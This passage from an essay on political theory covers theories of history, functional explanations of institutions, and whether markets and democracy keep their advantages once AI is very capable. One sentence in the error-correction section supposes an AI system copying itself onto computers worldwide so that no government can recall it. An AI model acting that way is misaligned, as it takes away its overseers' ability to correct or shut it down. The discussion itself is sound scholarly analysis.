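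Fukuyama's most concrete worry was equality. Liberalism and democracy both presuppose that people are equal in the respects that matter for rights. If rich parents could buy genetic improvements, they might over several generations produce a class that really was more intelligent, and its members could demand greater rights. A government might also try to breed obedience. Fukuyama told Walker that twentieth-century dictatorships used labour camps and propaganda to make people compliant, and failed in the end because human nature resisted. Better tools might overcome that resistance. In 2002 he proposed a political remedy, which was to steer biotechnology towards curing disease and away from redesigning people. But if liberal democracy will last only where governments choose the right policy on gene editing, its survival does not follow from a general tendency of history.

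When Walker suggested in 2025 that the problem lay in technologies that change human nature, Fukuyama replied that it applied to all technology. He said political forms will keep changing unless technological development stops. This makes his original argument look unstable. In that argument, science carries societies as far as capitalism and mass education, but science keeps advancing after they reach liberal democracy.

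He was much less willing to predict what AI in particular would do. He expected general-purpose AI to have huge consequences and to develop faster than institutions could adapt, but he compared forecasting its effects to asking Thomas Edison about the future uses of electricity. The one issue he named to watch was how much power people would give machines over decisions about human lives.

Walker also asked about a world in which machines do all useful work. Fukuyama rejected the premise, arguing that human desires have no limit and people will always find more to do. But even if unlimited desires always create more work, employers may not hire people to do it if machines are cheaper. Fukuyama also thought a universal basic income would fail, because people get their dignity from work and feel humiliated by being paid merely to exist. If he is right about dignity, mass unemployment would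 damage recognition even in a country that kept its elections and made everyone rich.

By 2026 he had loosened the idea of an ending further, telling Prospect that the end of history might be "a sort of cyclical thing". He argued that people value liberal government most when they remember living without it. Young Poles have no memory of communist rule, so some of them can imagine that the European Union is the real dictatorship. A country may then try illiberal government, discover how bad it is, and return. He was confident that American voters would push back against Trump in the November 2026 midterm elections, and he cited Orbán's recent fall from power as part of the same pattern. If he is right, countries tend to return to liberal democracy but can leave it again.

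### Wendt's world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt drew a more ambitious conclusion from the struggle for recognition. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) he argued that it will eventually produce a world state, meaning a single authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guessed that this would take 100 to 200 years, but his argument did not depend on the date. The world state would not need its own army. National armies could remain, as long as none could fight without common authorisation.

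Kant and Hegel had both stopped short of this. Kant's states keep their sovereignty, and Hegel's still fight wars. Wendt thought they had underestimated technology. States live in what scholars of international relations call anarchy, with no authority above them. Each arms itself for fear of the others, so weapons become more destructive and wars do more harm, while better communications make it possible to govern larger areas. Individuals and groups also continue to demand recognition. Wendt expected these pressures to move the world through five stages, each of the first four unstable in a way that leads to the next.

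| Stage | How states treat one another | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Any state may try to destroy any other | Nobody is secure |
| Society of states | States accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars | Wars become more destructive, and the people who die in them have little say |
| World society | States settle their disputes peacefully | Nothing protects them from a state that breaks the rules |
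| Collective security | All states defend any state under attack | Each can still withdraw and use force on its own |
| World state | Only a common authority can permit organised violence | Wendt considers this stage stable |

Most social scientists regard "teleological" as an insult, and Wendt spent much of the article defending teleological explanation. His main comparison was to a puppy, which will become a dog, without trying to, unless disease or death intervenes. He argued that a system can likewise develop towards an end that nobody in it is pursuing. Local interactions produce change, and the structure of the whole limits which changes can last.

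Vaughn Shannon objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), published with a reply from Wendt, that a world state is possible but not inevitable. Constructivists, of whom Wendt was the best known, hold that states' interests and enmities depend on shared ideas and are not fixed by nature. Wendt had written that anarchy is what states make of it. Shannon argued that states could therefore make something else of it, and that history could also go backwards.

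Wendt had tried to answer this objection in the original article. He wrote that people's choices affect the route and the speed, and can block progress for long periods, but that every route leads to the same end. To defend this, he has to show that no series of choices could block progress forever, and the comparison with a puppy does not help him. Biologists know what puppies become because they have watched many grow up, but there is only one international system, and nobody has seen it mature. Puppies can also die before they mature, and a large nuclear war might likewise destroy the international system before it does.

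A more specific difficulty for Wendt's theory is that most colonised peoples who fought for recognition in the twentieth century demanded states of their own. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193. Wendt could reply that groups need recognition as separate states before they will agree to merge. That may be true, but the theory would then fit both the break-up of empires and the union of states, so neither would be strong evidence for it. Nuclear weapons are also ambiguous evidence. As Wendt says, they make war between great powers far more destructive, but governments have responded mainly by deterring one another, which allows them to remain separate.

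### Direction and correction

These theories have to explain both why societies move along the path and why they would return to it after leaving it. To see the difference, suppose that a country's level of democracy is measured from 0 to 1, and that a coup lowers it by 0.3.

If the only force at work is a steady push,

yearly change = *d*,

then with *d* = 0.002 the country needs 150 years to regain the lost ground. The push is no stronger after the coup than before it, and one coup a century would be enough to cancel it out. If there is a correcting force instead, its strength grows with the distance from the goal:

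yearly change = *k* × (goal − present level).

With a *k* of 0.05, a country that was at the goal before the coup closes half the gap in about 14 years and more than 90% of it in 50. Both rules produce a rising trend in a country that starts below the goal, so a historian could easily mistake one for the other, but they produce different paths after a setback.

In Kant's theory, rivalry between states corrects rulers who take away their subjects' freedom. The more freedom a ruler takes, the poorer and weaker his state becomes, and the stronger the pressure from rival states to give it back. But Kant's federation is meant to end the most dangerous forms of this rivalry, and he warned that humanity's energies might fall asleep in a world at peace. A world state would have no outside rivals at all, so Wendt has to rely on the demand for recognition from within to correct it if it became a tyranny.

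For Fukuyama, too, the correction comes from people who will not put up with contempt. His cycle of generations adds a delay, since people may have to live under illiberal government before they reject it. They must also still be able to act on what they have learned. Hungarians could remove Orbán because their country still held elections that the opposition could win, whereas North Koreans have had more than seventy years to learn what dictatorship is like and have not been able to end it.

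## Explaining an institution by its benefits

Most North Koreans would probably be better off with a government they could vote out, but that benefit has not produced one. Yet people often explain institutions by their benefits, saying that democracies last because voters can correct bad policies, or that courts stay independent because businesses need them to be. These functional explanations hold that an institution exists or persists because of its beneficial effects.

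It is easy to mistake an ordinary claim about effects for a functional explanation. Williams, Coskuner and colleagues (2004), in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, a set of students' seminar notes with their teacher's comments, discuss a finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school. That is a claim about what breakfast does. A functional explanation would say that children eat breakfast *because* it improves their schoolwork. For this to be true, good marks would have to lead to more breakfasts, perhaps because parents notice the connection. The two claims have different forms:

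ordinary claim: institution → benefit

functional explanation: (institution → benefit) → institution persists

Evidence for the first arrow is not evidence for the second.

### Parsons on democracy and consent

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1964), in *Evolutionary Universals in Society*, made an argument of this kind for democracy. He began with eyes, which evolved separately in molluscs, insects and vertebrates, and which he thought animals needed to reach the higher levels of evolution. He called such a development an evolutionary universal, meaning that different systems are likely to develop it independently and cannot advance beyond a certain point without it. His examples in human society included bureaucracy, money and markets, laws that apply to everyone, and the "democratic association", which elects its leaders and gives all its members a vote.

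His argument for democracy has four steps:

1. The larger and more complex a society becomes, the more it needs effective political organisation, partly to uphold its laws.
2. Political power depends mainly on consent.
3. General faith in the system is not enough in a complex society, because people must also accept particular leaders and particular decisions.
4. Only a real share in choosing leaders and policies can secure that acceptance.

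A Soviet farmer might have believed in communism and still resented the official who ran the farm. Elections give people like this farmer a way to replace the official without rejecting the system.

Parsons concluded that communist government would prove unstable and would either move towards multiparty elections or fall back into less effective forms of organisation. He pointed out that communist parties took pride in educating their people. A party that refused to trust the people it had educated would eventually lose its legitimacy, but trusting them would mean giving up its monopoly of power.

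The prediction did well in Eastern Europe, where communist parties lost that monopoly in 1989 and 1990. But Russia held competitive elections in the 1990s and then became an autocracy again, although its people were no less educated. China's Communist Party has kept its monopoly while the country has grown into the world's second-largest economy. Parsons did think a society without democracy could survive in a niche, as bacteria still exist alongside humans, but it is hard to call a country of 1.4 billion people a niche. He could also have said that China would have advanced further as a democracy, which may be true but is almost impossible to check.

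Parsons explained what a society needs but not who will provide it, which is the main weakness of his argument. He knew that stable democracy is hard to establish because people in power have to give it up when they lose an election. He noted that British Conservatives had accepted a Labour government that built a welfare state and gave up India. But his general reason for expecting democracy to spread was that complex societies need consent, and that need alone does not give a defeated president a reason to leave office.

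### Cohen's version of Marx

Karl Marx's theory of history has a similar form but a different ending. *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, is its most careful modern defence. Marx distinguished a society's productive forces, such as its machines, raw materials and skills, from its relations of production, which determine who controls them. For example, a feudal lord had a right to part of his peasants' labour, whereas a capitalist owns the factory and hires workers who are free to leave.

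Cohen started from what he called the development thesis, that productive forces tend to grow more powerful throughout history. Marx held that these forces explain the relations of production. But he also thought the relations affect the forces, since competition makes capitalists invest in better machines. Cohen reconciled the two claims with a functional explanation, in which a society has its relations of production because they suit the development of its productive forces at that stage. In the same way, it has its laws and government because they stabilise those relations.

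In many European towns, for example, guilds limited how many apprentices a master could train and who could practise a trade. Those rules may have helped to preserve skills when production took place in small workshops, but they hindered factories that needed hundreds of workers. On Cohen's reading, the guilds lost their privileges because they had begun to hold production back.

This seems to put the effect before the cause. The output of a factory in 1850 cannot have caused someone to build it in 1840. Cohen's answer was that the factory was built because it was already true in 1840 that such a factory *would* raise output. Similarly, a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and its fragility helps explain why it breaks. Such explanations rely on what Cohen called consequence laws, which are general rules stating that whenever a certain change would have a certain effect, the change comes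 about.

If Marx was right, capitalism and the liberal political system that supports it would last only as long as they helped production grow, and would then give way as the guilds did. Parsons and Marx, as Cohen reads him, used the same kind of explanation but reached incompatible forecasts.

### Elster's objection

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster argued that most functional explanations in social science fail to show how an institution's benefits cause it to persist. Biologists can explain this step for inherited features. If a mutation helps an animal reproduce, the animal leaves more descendants and the mutation spreads. Biologists can therefore presume that a feature has a function until someone shows otherwise. Elster argued that social scientists cannot presume the same about institutions, because society has no general mechanism like natural selection.

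He accepted some functional explanations, for instance that competition in a market can select among firms. A shop may survive because it happens to have a good rule for setting prices, even if its owner doesn't know why the rule works. But each such explanation needs its own evidence.

Elster also pointed out that natural selection will usually eliminate a mutation that harms an animal now, even if it would have been useful ten generations later. People can accept a loss now for a later gain because they can foresee the gain. This difference is a serious difficulty for functional explanations of liberal institutions, because the losses from these institutions often come before the gains. A ruler who accepts legal limits loses power at once, while any growth that results may take decades. An unplanned process could easily eliminate the limits before they brought any benefit.

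A theorist who gives no mechanism can also fit almost any event to the theory by changing whose benefit counts. Elster complained that Marxist writing on the state did this. It held that a law that raises profits serves individual capitalists and a law that cuts them serves the long-term interests of the capitalist class, so no law could count against the theory. Defenders of liberal democracy make the same mistake if they treat growth as proof that democracy works and stagnation as a temporary sacrifice for its future benefits, because then no economic result could prove them wrong.

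Elster's remedy was a list of conditions. An institution's effect explains why a group has that institution only if:

1. the institution really produces the effect;
2. the effect benefits the group;
3. the people who maintain the institution do not intend the effect;
4. the group does not recognise that the institution produces the effect;
5. the effect helps to maintain the institution, through a chain of causes that runs through the group.

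Elster reserved the word "functional" for benefits that nobody intends or recognises. He reasoned that a ruler who keeps an institution for its known benefits is acting on a purpose, which we can explain like any other deliberate act. Other writers use the word more broadly, but they still have to show how the benefit keeps the institution going.

### Cohen's reply

Cohen answered that we can know that a benefit explains something before we know how it does. Williams and colleagues quote his example of a giraffe whose long neck helps it to feed. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that the neck developed because it was useful, although they had no good account of how its usefulness led to its development.

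Cohen thought they could do so by comparing cases. If animals tend to have a feature where it would be useful and lack it where it would not, its usefulness probably helps explain why they have it. A historian could likewise check whether guilds declined where factories would have raised output and survived where factories would not have.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that an explanation without a mechanism must be false. But historians have few societies to compare, and those societies copy one another. A third factor may also produce the pattern, as social class did in the breakfast example. A rich merchant class, for instance, might both weaken the guilds and build the factories, in which case the usefulness of abolishing the guilds would not explain why they were abolished.

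Knowing the mechanism matters even more for forecasting than for history. The British navy knew that lemon juice prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy returned on its Arctic expedition of 1875. The navy's knowledge was reliable only while it used the same fruit. Similarly, a historian might establish that growing economies have tended to acquire liberal institutions, but would have to know what caused this tendency to know whether it could survive a large change in the economy.

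### Who would keep the courts independent?

Suppose someone claims that a country's courts stay independent because they attract investment. Independent courts plausibly do attract it, since a company is more likely to build a factory if it can sue a government that tries to seize the factory. Parsons went further and called the English type of legal system a prerequisite of the first industrial revolution. But China has drawn in vast sums from abroad with courts that answer to the Communist Party, so independent courts are not the only way to attract investors.

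The benefit also has to be unintended. When the English Parliament took away the crown's power to dismiss judges at will in 1701, its members had recently seen kings use the courts against opponents, which gave them reasons to protect judges that had nothing to do with investment. If investment followed, it could have made merchants and lawyers richer and more numerous, and they might then have defended the judges to protect their own contracts and fees. None of them would have needed to know that the courts had helped to make them rich. This sequence would satisfy all of Elster's conditions, if a historian could show that it happened.

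Most people who make the claim mean, more simply, that a country keeps its courts independent because people can see that independent courts are good for the economy. In Elster's terms, this is an explanation by intention. It requires somebody who notices the benefit, gains from it and can act.

| Who | Would they notice? | Would they gain? | Could they act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler | Perhaps, after some years | Through higher taxes, at the price of control over the judges | Yes |
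| Foreign investors | Yes | Yes, unless private arbitration already protects them | Mainly by investing elsewhere |
| Local firms | Yes | Most would, but firms with friends in government might lose | Only if they organise |
| People who would get jobs | Rarely, because nobody sees a factory that a company decided not to build | Yes | By voting, if elections are fair |

Only the ruler can easily act alone, and he has the most to lose. The people who would get jobs might gain the most in total but are the least likely to know it. Independent courts could therefore make the country much richer without anyone having the knowledge, motive and power to protect them.

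Even a ruler who has all three may want only part of the institution. In 2004 Dubai set up a separate court for its new financial centre, with English as its language and experienced judges from abroad. The court gave investors a reliable place to settle commercial disputes, and the ruling family kept its political power. The desire for investment can explain why Dubai has independent commercial judges, but it gives the government no reason to let judges protect its critics.

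### Why rulers keep institutions that make society poorer

If better institutions would make a country richer, its people could in principle pay the ruler to accept them. This is a political version of the Coase theorem. According to the theorem, people who can bargain without cost and rely on each other to keep their agreements will settle on whatever arrangement produces the most value. They will do this no matter who holds power at the start, although that affects how they divide the gains.

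Daron Acemoglu (2002) explained in *Why Not A Political Coase Theorem?* why the benefits of a political institution often don't account for its existence. For example, a hypothetical ruler who controls the courts can seize property, which discourages investment but gives him a large share of a small economy.

| | Ruler controls the courts | Courts are independent |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 150 |
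| Ruler's income | 40 | 30 |
| Everyone else's income | 60 | 120 |

Independent courts would raise national income by half, but the ruler would lose 10. Everyone else would gain 60, so they could pay him 20 a year and leave both sides better off. He would then have 50 and they would have 100.

But nobody can enforce the deal. If the ruler keeps enough power to protect his payments, he can also take back control of the courts after investors have built their factories. If he gives up that power, the citizens can stop paying him. This is a commitment problem, meaning that a powerful party cannot make a believable promise if it will later have reason to break it. Private firms can usually rely on a court to enforce their contracts, but no court has authority over the ruler. He may therefore keep an arrangement that makes the country poorer, even if he knows that it does.

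Rulers may also fear for their position. According to a well-known story, Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to allow a steam railway because it might bring revolution into the country. The railway could have increased his revenue, but that would have been little use if he lost the throne.

Acemoglu contrasts this account with one in which leaders choose bad policies because they are mistaken about what works. The difference affects whether we should expect good institutions to spread as evidence accumulates. Evidence can correct a mistake, and some governments that believed in central planning abandoned it after seeing the results, but evidence will not persuade a ruler who already knows that reform would help the country and hurt him.

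Holcombe adds that even where political bargains work, most people take no part in them. A president, a few ministers and the owners of the largest companies can meet and agree on a policy that suits them all. Millions of consumers or taxpayers can't easily do the same, so the policy may be efficient for those who negotiated it but wasteful for everyone else.

Rulers can sometimes benefit from good institutions. In the example, a ruler who could still collect more than about 27% of the larger national income would gain from independent courts even without any payment. A ruler who expects to stay in office for decades has more reason to care about future growth than one who expects a coup next year. Whether good institutions suit the people in power depends on conditions like these, which differ between countries and can change.

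### From the best institutions to the ones that prevail

"Liberal institutions are best for society" therefore does not entail "liberal institutions will prevail". Someone could prove the first claim beyond doubt and still know very little about the second. To connect them, we need a mechanism that turns the benefit to society into a change in what powerful people do, or in which societies survive. There are at least four candidates:

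- Deliberate choice: people with power recognise the benefit, expect a share of it and adopt the institution. As in Dubai, they may adopt only the part that suits them.
- Imitation: governments copy what seems to work elsewhere. Sweden created an ombudsman to hear complaints against officials in 1809, and many countries have since done the same. But a government can also copy the form and leave out the substance, as the world's 57 electoral autocracies do with multiparty elections.
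- Competition: societies with better institutions grow faster, win more wars or attract more people than their rivals. This works only if the institutions that are good for a society's members also make it stronger.
- Bargaining: a ruler grants rights or a share of power in return for something he needs, such as taxes or soldiers. The people he bargains with must be able to withhold it.

Elster found no equivalent of natural selection in society. Competition between states comes closest, because a state could outlast its rivals without anyone knowing which of its institutions was responsible.

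## Whether liberal institutions would still perform better with advanced AI

Governments that adopt liberal institutions for their benefits have a reason to keep them only while the benefits last. Goldstein and Salib give the fullest argument that the benefits would last once AI is very capable. They defend markets and democracy as the best institutions but do not claim that these institutions must prevail.

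They identify the assumptions behind the standard arguments for markets and democracy, then ask whether AI, explosive industrial growth or space settlement would make those assumptions false. They take Marx as a warning. He saw real dangers in industrialisation, including low wages and concentrated wealth, but he did not foresee how markets and elections would respond, and wages are now far higher than in his time. The precedent is encouraging, but it is limited because the factories of Marx's day needed workers and an automated economy might not.

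### Prices and scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners cannot run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is spread among millions of people. Prices let these people coordinate without pooling what they know. If a large copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without hearing about the mine.

Goldstein and Salib distinguish between combining information and drawing it out of people. AI may let a planner combine information far better than Soviet officials could. But much of the information that matters in an economy is tacit, meaning people cannot easily put it into words. A commuter may not know how much she values a quiet carriage until a railway sells tickets for one. In 1968 Hayek went further and argued that some of this information does not exist until people face a price and choose,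 which would mean a planner could not collect it beforehand.

The argument therefore assumes that market choices provide information that nobody could get any other way. AI weakens this assumption somewhat, since a system with years of data about the commuter might predict her choice better than she could. But it would have learned from people's choices at real prices. To predict demand for a new product, or to detect a change in tastes, it would need data on new choices, and a planner who abolished the market would gradually run out of such data.

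A planner also needs honest reports. Soviet factory managers often hid how much their plants could produce, because a good year led to a higher target the next year. Faster computers would not have corrected their figures, although sensors in the factories might have exposed some of the lies.

Goldstein and Salib add that even an AI planner with perfect information could not improve on a well-functioning market. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient result, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A government can then reduce inequality through taxes and transfers. A planner might reach the same result more cheaply but could not make everyone better off. But no real market fully meets these conditions. Where a monopolist overcharges or a factory poisons a river, a good planner could in principle make everyone better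 off, so the comparison depends on how common such failures would be.

They expect most of them to become rarer. AI could make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and negotiate contracts, and governments with better measurements of pollution could tax it more accurately. They are also not very worried about monopoly, noting that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. But Standard Oil lost its position partly because the American government broke it up in 1911. A government that depended on one AI company for its army or its revenue might not dare to break that company up.

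### The case for central control

*Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), treats democracy and dictatorship as rival ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both. In the twentieth century nobody could process all the information in one place fast enough, which Harari considers one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

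He thinks AI may turn this weakness into an advantage, because machine learning works better with more data. A government that forced a billion citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records might develop better medicine than countries that protect privacy. In a conversation with National Geographic, he criticised the belief that a law of nature makes distributed systems always work better.

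von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed the explanations for democracy's past success and judged that its advantage in processing information is the one automation is most likely to remove. On this point von Knebel mostly repeats Harari's reasoning, so the review adds little independent support.

Harari's medical example suits his argument unusually well. DNA already exists in a form that a laboratory can read, but no comparable test can show what people will want to buy next year. Democracies can also collect medical data without forcing anyone to provide it. UK Biobank, a research project, has the genomes of about half a million volunteers.

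Hayek's argument supports markets rather than elections. China, for example, combines market prices with one-party rule. Even if AI left Hayek's argument intact, autocrats would have a good reason to keep their markets but no new reason to hold competitive elections.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer is more concerned with stability. In an essay reprinted by Nepali Times, he recalls a "J-curve" he drew two decades ago to relate a country's openness to its stability. On this curve, fully closed countries are fairly stable, fully open ones are more stable, and those in between are the most likely to crack under stress. He expects AI to make both fully closed and fully open countries more fragile at first. Later, he thinks, closed countries could become more stable than open ones as a few governments and companies gain control of the best models.

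Bremmer thinks societies could still avoid this if decentralised open-source models become dominant. He describes engineers and activists in Taiwan who are adapting an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to keep advanced AI under civic control. He also notes that printing, railways and broadcasting all disrupted politics before new institutions restored some balance. His evidence for a lasting trend towards closed government has weakened, because one of his examples is Hungary, where Orbán has since lost power. Even a stable government may perform badly, as North Korea's has.

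### Innovation under an autocrat

Goldstein and Salib's case for markets also rests on innovation. Firms that invent something useful earn profits, and competitors replace firms that stagnate. Rewarding inventors would serve no purpose if useful ideas ran out. Goldstein and Salib think that may never happen, because a field's inventions can begin once its basic laws are discovered, as they did in computer science after the theory of computation. If they are right, AI that speeds up research would make competition between inventors more valuable.

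It is less clear whether innovation also needs democracy. The threat of seizure that discourages investment under an autocrat should discourage inventors too. Von Knebel reports that one study of 132 countries over 37 years found less technological innovation in autocracies, but others found no such link. Von Knebel sees no obvious reason why AI systems, if they come to do most research, would do it better in a democracy.

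*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines a case in which a ruler wants a new technology for his own protection. The study matches 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts and with the software releases of 7,837 Chinese firms that worked on facial recognition.

In China, local police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest, with purchases about 0.2 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of additional unrest. Because a common cause such as rapid local growth might have raised both, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in the country. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but has no obvious direct effect on what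 the police buy. This estimate of the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

To test whether the technology worked, the study measured how much weather that favours protest increased unrest in different places. The weather's effect was about a quarter smaller where security agencies had previously bought one standard deviation more AI. When the study counted AI and high-resolution cameras together, the weather's effect was about half as large. AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect modern or competent local government. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and places that bought more police AI may have differed in ways the study did not measure.

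The contracts also helped the firms. Those that won their first security contract after a period of high unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. The firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms in places with similar unrest whose first contract came from another kind of public body. One likely reason is that the contracts gave them money and a lot of police data, which they could use to develop other products. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

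Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other under two conditions. The technology must make the ruler more secure, and his demand for it must lead to inventions with other uses. Facial recognition meets both conditions, but encrypted messaging would fail the first because it helps people organise out of the government's sight.

Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they counted new products, most of which were not major breakthroughs, and that they could not tell whether work on facial recognition drew talent away from other fields. They do not claim that China's stability or its success in AI is mainly due to repression, and they accept that the fear of losing property may outweigh the effect they found. They also note that military spending in democracies has led to commercial inventions, including the internet.

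The study has no democratic comparison group, so it cannot show that autocracies innovate more. But it is good evidence against the view that an autocracy must choose between political control and new technology. It weakens Goldstein and Salib's case for markets much less, because the autocrat was a large customer in a market where firms competed for contracts and also sold to private customers.

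### Why a large electorate gets public goods

If markets can innovate under an autocrat, the case for elections needs a basis other than innovation. Goldstein and Salib's most detailed argument comes from selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003. The selectorate is everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the group within it whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. In a democracy with majority rule, the coalition is just over half of the selectorate. An autocrat may let everyone vote but depends on the support of only a few generals, officials and businessmen.

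The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power and will buy support as cheaply as they can. Suppose a leader in a country of a million people has $100 million to spend. He can divide it among his coalition or build a water system that is worth $300 to every resident.

| Supporters the leader needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of the water system to each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $300 |
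| 100,000 | $1,000 | $300 |
| 500,001 | about $200 | $300 |

With a small coalition, he keeps more loyalty by handing out cash. With half the country to please, he does better to build the water system, even if he cares nothing for public health. If each dollar spent on a public good produces *m* dollars of benefit across the whole population, then the public good is the better offer when

winning coalition ÷ population > 1/*m*.

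Here *m* is 3, so the leader switches to the water system once he needs more than a third of the population.

This argument holds only if some public goods are still worth providing, and Goldstein and Salib reasonably expect that some will be. Scientific discoveries, for example, can benefit any number of people at once, so they become more valuable as the population grows. But the formula also implies that more productive research could reduce democracy's advantage over autocracy. If AI made research so productive that *m* rose to 100, even a leader who needed the support of only 2% of the population would choose to fund it, and everyone would gain.

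The leader must also depend on a large coalition. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change this as long as votes decide who governs. But in their model they assume that leaders have to respect the votes, which might not be true of a leader with automated police.

They do worry about who would count as a voter. People can't easily gain votes by having children, because raising a child is expensive and parents cannot choose how the child will vote. But if AI systems could vote, a rich person could pay for the computing power to run millions of copies that shared his opinions. A leader could then satisfy what looked like an enormous winning coalition by pleasing that one person.

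Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. A constitution could deny the vote to any AI that merely carries out someone's wishes, since its owner already has a vote. It could also cap the AI share of the total vote, limit how fast AI systems reproduce, or require random variation in the opinions of new ones. Letting only humans vote would be the simplest solution, but it would be hard to defend if some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own. They leave that question open.

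### Voters' judgement and the removal of bad governments

A much older argument for democracy is that many voters together judge better than one person. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a version of it in 1785. Suppose voters must choose between two policies, and each has a 55% chance of picking the better one. If they judge independently, the majority in a group of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 about 99.9%.

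Goldstein and Salib concede that advanced AI may weaken this argument. If a single forecaster with good AI could be right 99% of the time, a large electorate would have little to add. AI could also undermine the independence of voters' judgments, which the theorem requires. A thousand voters who take their opinions from the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority vote may be little more accurate than a single answer from the chatbot.

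Their argument from error correction relies on less from voters, who only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy will work. The losing party accepts defeat because it expects another chance to win, and the new government can reverse the policy without bloodshed.

Goldstein and Salib think this argument becomes stronger with advanced AI. Governments will face choices with a wider range of possible results, so they will probably make large mistakes more often. If technology allowed people to live much longer, a bad dictator might also stay in power for centuries.

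These points show that error correction would be more valuable, but elections might become worse at providing it. Voters have to recognise failure, and Harari fears that whoever learns to manipulate people's emotions cheaply and reliably could decide the results while elections continue. Mistakes must also be reversible. A new government can repeal a bad tax law, but it may not be able to recall an AI system that has copied itself onto computers around the world.

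### A free and rich future that falls short

All of these arguments judge institutions by familiar results such as prosperity, useful inventions and responsive government. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use a far more demanding standard. They divide the value of the future into two parts. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value. "Flourishing" is how good the future would be, on average, if humanity does avoid one. The two multiply:

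expected value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing.

If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% (both figures are invented), the future has an expected value of 8% of the best we could hope for. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise this only to 10%. Raising Flourishing to 30% instead would bring it to 24%.

Few people would guess that Flourishing is as low as 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a free and rich society could miss most of what is valuable without noticing. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a post that summarises the essay, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything they like. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this future could still be far from the best one, though most readers would consider it close to ideal.

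There is some historical evidence that liberal institutions can coexist with serious moral wrongs. The United States held competitive elections and protected private property for decades while millions of its people were enslaved. Rich democracies today raise billions of animals in cramped factory farms. If animal suffering matters as much as some philosophers think, factory farming is a moral disaster that most voters barely consider. A future liberal society could similarly mistreat digital minds, or leave unused most of the space that could have been filled with happy lives.

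Part of the argument depends on whether such failures add up or multiply. Suppose the value of the future depends on ten different things, and society gets each of them 80% right. The future is then 80% as good as it could be if we average the ten scores, but only 11% as good if we multiply them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of such factors, an average future might have almost none of the value of a near-best one. Multiplication is plausible in some cases, since a large population is no benefit if everyone in it is miserable, but it is less plausible that bad art would ruin the value of good health.

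Moorhouse and MacAskill define the percentages through gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a fifty-fifty gamble between the better future and extinction within a few hundred years is exactly as good as the lesser future for certain. Many people would refuse to risk the common-sense utopia, a free and happy society, on such a gamble, however good the alternative. By this definition, they must think that it has more than half the value of the best possible future.

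*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) calls a moral view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. A simple example is the view that a world with twice as many happy people is always twice as good. On that view, a society that settled one galaxy when it could have settled a billion would have missed nearly all the value it could have achieved. The claim that a liberal future would miss most of what matters depends on fussy views, so it is only as convincing as they are.

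Even on those views, a future that achieves only a small percentage of what is possible need not be miserable. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining such futures as barren or hollow, since our own world with all its pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. The best futures can also be a narrow target without being hard to reach. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The outcome depends on whether enough people would try to find out what is best and act on it.

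### Choosing institutions instead of outcomes

Goldstein and Salib reply by distinguishing the question of which outcome is best from the question of which institutions are best. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a future good, and may always disagree, but they can still ask which institutions are likely to produce more value than the alternatives. If liberal institutions would achieve only 10% of the possible value and nothing else would do better, they are still the right choice.

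Their target here is viatopia, a later idea of MacAskill's. He proposes that we aim for a society well placed to reach a very good future, rather than aiming directly at an ideal society. He defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of reaching the best feasible outcome with certainty.

Goldstein and Salib test this threshold with a hypothetical choice. A small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy. The coup would have a 20% chance of success, and if it succeeded, society would reach 50% of the possible value, which counts as a viatopia. If society instead kept its liberal institutions, it would certainly reach 45%, just below the threshold. The coup has an expected value of 20% × 50% = 10%, far worse than 45%, but only the coup offers any chance of a viatopia.

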